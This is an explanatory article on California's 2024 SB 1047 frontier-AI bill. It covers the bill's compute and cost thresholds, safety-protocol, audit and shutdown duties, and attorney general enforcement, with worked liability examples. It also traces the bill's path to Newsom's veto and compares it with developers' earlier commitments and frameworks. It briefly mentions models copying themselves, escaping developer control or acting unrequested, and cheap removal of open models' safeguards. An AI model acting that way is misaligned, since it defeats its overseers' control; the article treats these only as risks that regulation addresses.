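# California's SB 1047 and what it showed about AI developers' support for safety rules

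## What was SB 1047, and what became of it?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill to regulate the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that train such models to write and follow safety plans and undergo outside audits. It would also have made them liable in court if their failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on the power grid. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

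Most of the companies SB 1047 covered had already publicly promised similar measures. At the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers made voluntary commitments that included testing their models for dangerous capabilities. No court can enforce those commitments as such. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, said in his office's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) similarly wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Yet most of the large developers opposed the bill. It isn't obvious what their opposition shows, because a company can sincerely intend to run a safety test and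 still have good grounds to object to a particular statute that requires it.

### The models in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable and expensive general-purpose AI models of its time, like those behind ChatGPT, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Training means running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting its many billions of numerical parameters, also called weights, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications performed during training.

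SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, with compute that cost more than $100 million. A laptop performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. A data centre running at 10^20 operations a second, the minimum peak speed in the bill's definition of a computing cluster, would need about twelve days. In practice it would take longer, since real clusters run well below their theoretical peak.

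Compute is only a proxy for danger, but it is attractive to legislators because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the threshold at about ten times the compute of any model then in existence, and noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. The committee also accepted that the number might become outdated, since models of 10^26 operations could turn out to be harmless, or smaller ones could become capable of causing a catastrophe. Its remedy was to let a state body revise the compute figure from 2027, while leaving the $100 million floor for the legislature to change.

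The bill's cost threshold excluded nearly all other developers. In a July interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), Wiener said he had in mind "the large labs like Google or Meta or OpenAI" and that the bill did not cover startups.

Fine-tuning also caused a good deal of trouble in the debate. It is additional training of a finished model on new data, usually to suit it to some task, and it costs far less than the original training. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). By OpenAI's account, a model's behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or tens of millions of times less data. A model that was safe when it left its developer might therefore become unsafe at little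 expense, and a law has to settle who is then responsible. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible up to a limit. It treated a fine-tune of at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model with a new responsible party, and the final bill added a cost threshold of $10 million for such fine-tunes.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models are the best-known American example. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use a model and shut it off, but it can't do either with copies that other people have downloaded. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but concern remained that developers would be held responsible for other people's modifications.

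### Rules and lawsuits

A legislature can try to make a company careful through rules or through liability. A company that ignores a rule breaks the law whether or not anyone gets hurt, and often a regulator applies the rule. Liability works through the courts, where someone who has been harmed sues and a judge or jury decides whether the defendant must pay. For example, a hotel without working smoke alarms violates the fire code even if there is never a fire, but it becomes liable to guests only if a fire harms them. In most such lawsuits the standard is negligence, so the defendant is judged on whether it took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person in its position would take given the known risks.

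SB 1047 drew on both. It imposed duties that began before training did, and it let the attorney general sue developers that broke them. How far the attorney general could act before any harm occurred (pre-harm enforcement) became one of the most contested points in the bill. Early versions also created a dedicated regulator, the Frontier Model Division, within the state's Department of Technology, but it was removed from the bill by the end of the summer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the division's tasks would have included reviewing developers' annual reports certifying their compliance.

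### From draft to veto

Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, first published the idea in September 2023 as SB 294, an intent bill. Legislators use intent bills as placeholders to collect comments, and these bills cannot move through the normal process. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described a plan with most of the later bill's elements: safety testing, disclosure to the state, liability for foreseeable harm, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers. Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024.

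In California's legislature, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside organisations that propose it or campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that statement. Economic Security California Action supported the bill out of concern about corporate power, and its director, Teri Olle, emphasised CalCompute as a counterweight to the "handful of corporate actors" in the market. Encode Justice is a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur. The launch announcement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale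 Artificial Intelligence*, includes the sponsors' statements and Wiener's reason for acting at state level, which was that Congress was paralysed and President Biden's executive order on AI might not last. Wiener later said that he would probably not have proposed the bill if Congress had passed one.

SB 1047 met little opposition in the Senate. Three committees approved it in April and May with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to the bill history that BillSponsor reproduces in *California Senate Bill 1047*.

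The Assembly, the lower house, changed the bill more. Its privacy committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on 18 June with substantial amendments. These placed the Frontier Model Division under a five-member board, let it update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and removed an exemption for developers that could show in advance that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The committee also recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers, shortly after current and former employees of AI companies had published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9 to 1 on 2 July, with further amendments.

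Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders wrote to lawmakers against the bill, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent a letter on 23 July offering support if Wiener made a list of changes, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 with amendments that met some of those requests, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the criminal penalty for lying to the state. The amended bill relied less on a regulator and more on the attorney general and the courts, though a smaller state board still had to approve updates to the definition of a covered model. Wiener and the committees had amended the text ten times since February, counting a last set of changes on 22 August.

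The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Ghaffary's *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (2024) gave an early count of 41 to 9, CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers state politics, printed 48 to 15, and Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. The counts probably differ because Assembly members can add or change votes after the first count. More significantly, at least 13 of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning cast no vote on SB 1047. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again. It agreed to the changes on 29 August by 30 to 9, whereas only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

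The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September. Eight members of Congress from California had already urged him to reject it. He vetoed it on 29 September, arguing chiefly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored where people used them. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken two thirds of each house. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had won there. Wiener replied that "voluntary commitments from industry are not enforceable and rarely work out well", in a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

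### How a company takes a position

The developers' letters followed the usual practice in Sacramento, where a company that wants lawmakers to count its view writes to the bill's author and to the committees that will hear the bill. A company can also state its position at a hearing. In the transcript of the 18 June hearing in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains that each side has two witnesses, who speak for two minutes each, and that everyone else then comes up to give a name, an affiliation and a position.

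Besides plain support and opposition, the standard positions on a bill include two conditional ones. "Support if amended" means that a company will back the bill once certain changes are made, and "oppose unless amended" means that it will fight the bill until they are. Two companies could request the same changes under different labels, and the labels would still indicate different positions if the bill's author refused. Lobbyists often go neutral once the author has met their objections. In the same session, for example, the California Chamber of Commerce dropped its opposition to a bill on pesticide use near schools and listed itself as neutral after amendments narrowed the bill to the more dangerous products (CalChamber, 2024).

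The chamber made no such offer on SB 1047. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the kind of notice lobbyists send legislators just before a vote, the chamber and allied trade associations wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. They also cited the White House commitments, which many of their members had signed, in arguing for a national approach. Wiener argued that the same sort of promise should make a state law easy to accept.

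A company can also let trade associations argue for it, so the lack of a letter from the company itself is weak evidence that it is neutral.

Three of the six developers in the table below are hard to classify. Microsoft took much less part in the public argument than OpenAI, Google or Meta. It is classified on the basis of a letter to lawmakers, which LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* mentioned among those of the bill's opponents in mid-August, before the rewrite. Anthropic's position changed during the summer. After the August amendments, it wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though some provisions still worried it, according to Bensinger (2024), in *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. Axios, in *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024), called this "cautious support". Elon Musk, who ran xAI, said publicly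 that California should pass the bill, but his opinion as owner is weaker evidence than a registered company position.

| Developer | Final position on SB 1047 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Bensinger |
| Google | Opposed | CalMatters |
| Meta | Opposed | CalMatters |
| Microsoft | Opposed, by a letter that predates the August rewrite | LAist |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after the August rewrite | Axios |
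| xAI | In favour, through Musk's personal statement | Bensinger |

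## What would the bill have required, and when could a developer be sued?

The bill kept changing while developers took those positions, and some popular accounts describe drafts that the legislature had already abandoned. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled bill, the final version that both houses passed and sent to Newsom. It would have required a developer to write down how it would prevent a catastrophe, follow that plan, and publish enough for outsiders to check. The attorney general could have sued over any violation, but could generally have collected a fine from a developer only if the violation had caused harm or was about to.

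### The models and the harms

A model was covered only if it met both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. The developer estimated the cost using the average market price of cloud compute when training began, so a company with its own data centres couldn't get below the cost threshold by counting only its electricity bill.

California's Government Operations Agency could revise the compute figures from 2027. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a clause-by-clause commentary that favours the bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this was mostly a power to exempt developers, because the dollar figures could only rise with inflation while compute gets cheaper over time. If 10^26 operations cost $50 million in 2027, a developer would need twice that many to reach the $100 million floor. Lowering the compute figure would therefore bring in no new developers, but raising it far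 enough would exempt some.

The original developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, such as giving the model new tools. Some fine-tuned copies also counted, though the clause specifying which ones was badly drafted.

Everything in the bill was aimed at "critical harm", which had four forms:

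- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
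- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The text does not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries were enough. The last item is also open-ended, although the words "comparable severity" limit it to harms about as severe as the others.

The exclusions narrowed the definition considerably. Harm from information didn't count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information without a covered model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, illustrates "ordinary" in a note on the August changes (*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). Obscure virology papers may be public, but if it takes an expert to combine them into a weapon, harm from a model that combined them would count. The bill also excluded harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially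 contributed.

The broadest exclusion covered any harm the developer had not caused or "materially enabled" by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. For example, if a terrorist had used a chatbot to proofread a ransom note, its developer would not have been responsible for the bomb.

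### Before training

Before starting to train a model, a developer would have had to set up security against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, at a level that matched the risk. The bill mentions "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded attackers such as state hacking groups.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping any training of the model and every copy under the developer's control. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider that a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company depended on the model.

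The main document was the safety and security protocol (SSP). The developer decided what precautions went into it, and no official had to approve it before training began. But the requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. A promise to "test thoroughly" would presumably fail that standard, while a promise to run a named set of tests and withhold the model above a stated score would pass. The protocol also had to cover:

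- how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- how those tests allowed for later modifications, including fine-tuning
- the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous model
- the conditions for a full shutdown
- the procedure for changing the protocol itself.

The bill would have made senior staff responsible for seeing that the company followed its protocol as written. The company would have had to review the protocol every year, publish it, and publish any material change within 30 days. It could have blacked out trade secrets, confidential information and details whose release would endanger the public, but the attorney general could have demanded the full version.

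A developer that carefully followed its protocol could still have broken the law if the protocol was poor, because a separate clause would have required it to take reasonable care to adopt any other appropriate measures against critical harm.

### Before use or release

The next set of duties applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. *California Dreamin* (2024), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, noted that the July text mentioned only commercial and public use, which left it unclear how the bill treated in-house models. The enrolled text also covered use inside the company, so a developer would have had to complete the assessment before using an unreleased model to write its own production software.

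The developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests and results detailed enough for a third party to repeat the testing. It would then have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to the model.

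If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. This was the bill's strongest provision, but it barred only unreasonable risk, so the developer didn't have to prove the model safe. In negligence law, as Mowshowitz stresses, reasonableness involves weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it might prevent, so a developer could lawfully release a model that carried some risk. The developer would make that judgement first, and a court might review it later, possibly after a disaster.

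### After release

From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required a developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor's report had to identify any violations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer had to publish it with the same kinds of redaction as the protocol.

The developer would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing the model and every year after that. The statement had to include an estimate of the critical harms the model might cause and of the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. Signing it would have been uncomfortable for an executive, because the attorney general would want to know why the company had released a model with a high estimate, and a low estimate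 could look careless after an accident.

Developers would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. An event could qualify even if no one was hurt, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm and involved theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the company's controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

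The bill would have let employees report violations to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and barred developers from retaliating. Employees could also have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm when no law had been broken, even from a model too small for the bill to cover. The term "employee" included contractors and unpaid safety advisers. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever had raised a concern.

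The bill would also have applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough compute to train a covered model, the company would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

### The Board of Frontier Models

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the Government Operations Agency would have had to update the compute thresholds, write binding rules for auditors, and issue guidance on preventing critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve all three before they took effect.

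The bill gave the board nine members. The governor would appoint five, subject to Senate confirmation: one member of the open-source community, one member of the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker of the Assembly would choose two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose two people of any background. No member could have a financial interest in an entity the board regulated, which would make it hard for the industry member to come from a large developer.

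The board would have had no power to license models, review individual protocols or fine anyone. Developers would have had to "consider" the agency's guidance, along with industry practice and federal standards, but wouldn't have had to follow it. Audits would have begun a year before the binding rules for auditors were due, so in the first year auditors would have had little to guide them besides the "best practices" of a profession that barely existed.

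### What the attorney general could do

Only the attorney general could sue a developer under the bill's main provisions. However, whistleblowers could ask a court for a temporary order against a company that had silenced or punished them.

Starting in 2026, the bill would have allowed civil penalties, which are fines paid to the state, for a violation that caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation.

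The bill's text didn't require prior harm for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. If a developer was about to release a model without running the tests in its own protocol, the attorney general could ask a judge to block the release until the company ran them, though the judge could refuse. Calvin notes that California courts already reserve injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and describes the bar as "high but reachable when truly necessary".

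The attorney general's power to sue was wider than some supporters of the bill believed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which corrects opponents' errors, stated that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. But the enrolled text allows a suit for any violation of the Act, and the remedies include an injunction. The harm that triggers a penalty doesn't have to be critical either. Suppose a developer ignored its protocol and criminals used its model in an attack that cost a city $20 million. That is far below the $500 million threshold for critical harm, but the violation has arguably damaged property. A developer would reply that the duties exist to prevent catastrophes, not smaller losses, and it isn't clear which argument would win.

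The harm requirement for penalties still had odd results. A cloud provider that failed to identify a large customer could be fined up to $50,000 even if no harm resulted. A developer that never wrote a safety protocol would face no fine until someone was hurt or in imminent danger. Until then, the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to write one and pay legal fees.

Many of the duties came down to reasonable care, and the bill listed four factors for judging it, none of them conclusive:

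- the quality of the developer's SSP
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the SSP and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk.

Under the comparison with peers, each published protocol could have been used as evidence in judging the others. If four companies tested whether fine-tuning could remove their safeguards and a fifth didn't, the fifth would have had to explain why. The comparison could also have protected developers with poor protocols if everyone else's were poor too. A court could still have found the whole industry careless, since the factors were only guides.

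In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, which discusses an earlier draft, the law professor Weil (2024) argued that the bill should go further and impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. Under SB 1047, a developer that had taken reasonable care and met its other duties would owe nothing, even if its model caused a catastrophe.

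The bill would have left all other law in place, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, so victims could still have sued a developer themselves. As Brookings points out, AI developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law. SB 1047 would have made a lack of care a violation even before anyone was hurt. It would also have voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability or shifted it to customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying.

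### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on compute to train a model, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Criminals later use the model to attack an electricity grid and cause $600 million of damage. The model is over both thresholds, and the attack would count as a critical harm if the model conducted it or gave precise instructions for it, since the damage is large enough.

To win, the attorney general would first have to show that the developer broke one of its duties. For example, the developer might have promised in its protocol to test whether the model could attack industrial control systems, and managers might have skipped the test to meet a launch date. The state could prove that breach fairly easily by comparing the protocol with the test records. Causation is harder to prove. The state would have to persuade the court that the test would probably have revealed the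 danger, that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back, and that the criminals couldn't have managed the attack without the model. In a civil case, the state usually has to show that each point is more likely true than not.

If the state won, the penalty for a first violation would be capped at $15 million, which is 10% of the model's $150 million compute cost. The cap for a later violation would be $45 million, still only 7.5% of the $600 million in damage. The first-violation cap would reach $600 million only if the compute had cost $6 billion.

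Damages had no such cap. The attorney general could seek them under the bill, though it didn't make clear whether the money would go to the state or to the victims. The grid's owner and customers could also sue for negligence. A court wouldn't make the developer pay twice for the same loss, and it might award the grid's owner less if the owner had neglected its own security. Still, the developer could owe close to $600 million, or 40 times the first penalty cap. It could also owe punitive damages if there was clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

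The difference matters when a company decides how much to spend on safety. Suppose an extra $5 million of testing would cut the chance of such an attack by two percentage points. The testing would save the company an expected $300,000 if it faced a $15 million penalty and $12 million if it faced $600 million in damages, so it would be worth its cost only in the second case.

Since negligence law already allowed those damages, the bill's main effect after a disaster would have been to make them easier to win. Mowshowitz largely agrees, saying that the bill added a written plan to judge the company against and clear authority for the attorney general to sue. As a hypothetical example, if the written plan raised the chance of a successful $600 million claim from 30% to 50%, the developer's expected damages would rise by $120 million, eight times the first penalty cap.

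Damages deter less well in the very worst cases. A company can't pay out more than it has, so it might lose the same amount whether a catastrophe costs $500 billion or $5 trillion. An injunction avoids this problem because it comes before the harm. It can also be expensive. If the model in the example were going to earn $30 million a month, a one-month court-ordered delay would cost the developer twice the maximum first penalty.

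### When someone else modifies the model

Now suppose the criminals got the model from a third party that had fine-tuned it for $5 million. The third party spent less than $10 million, so it isn't a "developer" and has no duties under the bill, though it might be liable under other law. The bill's supporters believed the original developer would still be responsible. The section-by-section summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, and Mowshowitz writes that the original developer remains responsible for cheap fine-tunes.

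The enrolled text classes a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

This was almost certainly a drafting mistake. In the June draft analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, any fine-tune up to 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative, whatever it cost. In August the drafters added a $10 million minimum to the definition of a new covered model to spare small fine-tuners. They seem to have pasted the same words into the definition of a derivative, where they exclude the cheapest modifications. Calvin's note describes the minimum as a protection for people who fine-tune and gives no sign that it was meant to release original developers. The error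 seems to have confused lawyers too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats the clause as written, while Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, describes a derivative as a fine-tune of *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations, which is the test for a new covered model.

The mistake matters because it affects cheap modifications, which attackers can most easily afford. Brookings cites evidence that someone could remove the safeguards from leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A court would probably have avoided the literal reading, because the Act told judges to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes and required every developer to test for the risks of later modification, however little the modification cost. The attorney general could also have argued that the original model had materially enabled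 the attack. But a developer facing a $600 million claim would certainly have argued for the literal reading.

If the third party spends $20 million, the cost is over the minimum, and who is responsible depends on the price of compute. The original model cost $1 million for every 10^24 operations. At that price, $20 million buys 2 × 10^25 operations, which is too few to create a new covered model, so the original developer remains responsible. If the price has halved by the time of the fine-tuning, $20 million buys 4 × 10^25 operations, which is enough. The third party then becomes the developer of a new covered model and must write its own protocol and pay for its own audits.

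| Fine-tuning by a third party | Operations | Status of the result | Developer responsible under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million, original compute price | 5 × 10^24 | Unclear, because of the drafting error | Probably the original one |
| $20 million, original compute price | 2 × 10^25 | Derivative | The original one |
| $20 million, half the original price | 4 × 10^25 | New covered model | The third party |

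In the last case the size of the penalty is also uncertain, because the cap depends on the cost of the compute "used to train the covered model". That could mean the $20 million of fine-tuning alone or the original $150 million as well, so the third party's maximum penalty for a first violation would be either $2 million or $17 million. The original developer's own protocol had to address the chance that someone would turn its model into another dangerous one, and the attorney general could still have sued the developer if it had left that out.

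## What safety rules had developers already promised or asked for?

Many of SB 1047's duties resembled measures that the companies it covered had already promised or asked for. In the fifteen months before the legislature passed the bill, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US Senate for mandatory safety tests, and every large American developer signed public safety commitments. Three of these developers also adopted written frameworks for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release.

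### Altman and Amodei at the Senate

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for the two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. Before deployment, a model would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and escaping its developer's control. Independent experts would check in required audits whether it met the standard.

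Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman agreed that it should. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, didn't want a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems and saw no need for them with the models of the time. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needs a licence, though he would rather use capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. He also wanted lighter rules for startups, individual researchers and the open-source community.

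SB 1047 fit most of those limits, since its thresholds excluded small companies and every model that existed then. It was also milder than Altman's plan, because no official would have had to approve a model before its release. The biggest difference is that Altman asked for a federal agency, while SB 1047 was a state bill.

Altman was vaguer about liability. Graham asked whether people harmed by an AI tool could sue the company that made it. Altman replied that companies should have "clear responsibility", a phrase that fits almost any liability rule, including the negligence law that already applied.

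Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His main worry was biological weapons. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed to cause large-scale harm. They found that the models of the time could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) projected that models might fill in all the missing steps within two to three years if developers took no precautions.

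His figures for the growth in the number and speed of chips imply that training compute was growing by a factor of roughly 3 to 10 a year. SB 1047's threshold was about ten times the compute used to train the largest models of mid-2024, so at that rate new models would reach it in between one year and a little over two. The bill therefore targeted roughly the generation of models he had warned about.

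Amodei asked for a "testing and auditing regime" in which new models would have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. He noted that Anthropic and others had just promised the White House this kind of testing, and suggested that Congress go further by making the tests mandatory for all models and setting the standard for passing. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary. He also told the senators that the science of testing AI was at a very early stage, so he proposed funding research on measurement and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, oversee the process.

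In one respect this was stricter than SB 1047, which let each developer choose its own tests.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

The promise Amodei mentioned was four days old. Seven companies had made it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Those closest to SB 1047 were to:

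- test models through internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff
- share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests.

The red-teaming was to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself. The commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, so they didn't cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. A company could test a model, find that it helped with weapons, publish a report on the result and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

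The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. So they had signed a document that anticipated regulation, although it didn't specify what the regulation should contain or which government should write it.

The Seoul commitments added what had been missing about release. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the same day that California's Senate first passed SB 1047. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They included all six developers whose positions on SB 1047 appear in the table above.

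AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the companies' commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. If no precaution could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy" it at all.

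The companies kept a lot of discretion. Each set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could withhold commercially sensitive details. They could also change their approach as the science developed, if they explained the changes publicly.

Some participants expected laws to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called the commitments a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". He also directed the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored SB 1047, so his view is weak evidence of what the other signatories thought. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was particularly glad that companies could refine their approaches as the science developed.

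### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Under each, the company tests every new generation of models for specified dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to handle germs. A model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, for example, would need level 3 protections, including much tighter security for its weights. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready in time.

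OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that score was high or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The company defined "critical capability levels" and planned regular tests to give warning before a model reached one, but it was less definite about what it would do after such a warning.

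These documents closely resemble the SSP that SB 1047 would have required. Anthropic (2024) called them "broadly similar in spirit" in its July letter on the bill. By then, Anthropic had applied its policy to two major product launches and considered the policy a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model. It also reported that the first launch had exposed many ambiguities in the policy, even though Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting it.

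Meta, Microsoft and xAI had no comparable framework when the legislature voted on SB 1047. They had only promised at Seoul to publish one.

### The promises and the bill compared

The table sets the main duties in the final bill beside what developers had promised or requested by August 2024.

| Duty under SB 1047 | Earlier promise or request | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Test for catastrophic misuse before release | Promised at the White House and in Seoul | A legal duty, with records that let others repeat the tests |
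| Publish a safety plan | Promised in Seoul, by February 2025 | Required contents and a standard of reasonable care |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Promised in Seoul, at thresholds each company chose | A legal test, "unreasonable risk", that a court could apply |
| Protect model weights | Promised at the White House and in Seoul | Security that matches the risk, including from state hackers |
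| Follow the plan as written | Promised in Seoul in general terms, with freedom to change approach | A duty the state could enforce |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | Altman and Amodei asked for audits; the commitments covered outside testing | A mandatory audit of legal compliance |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | General promise to share information on risks | A deadline and a report to the attorney general |
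| Give the attorney general the full plan and audit | Promise in Seoul to share details with trusted bodies, "as appropriate" | Access whenever the attorney general asked |
| Be able to shut a model down | None in either set of commitments | A new duty |
| Protect whistleblowers | None in either set of commitments | New rights for employees and contractors |
| Pay penalties or damages for violations | None; Altman had accepted that an agency could revoke a licence | Lawsuits by the attorney general |

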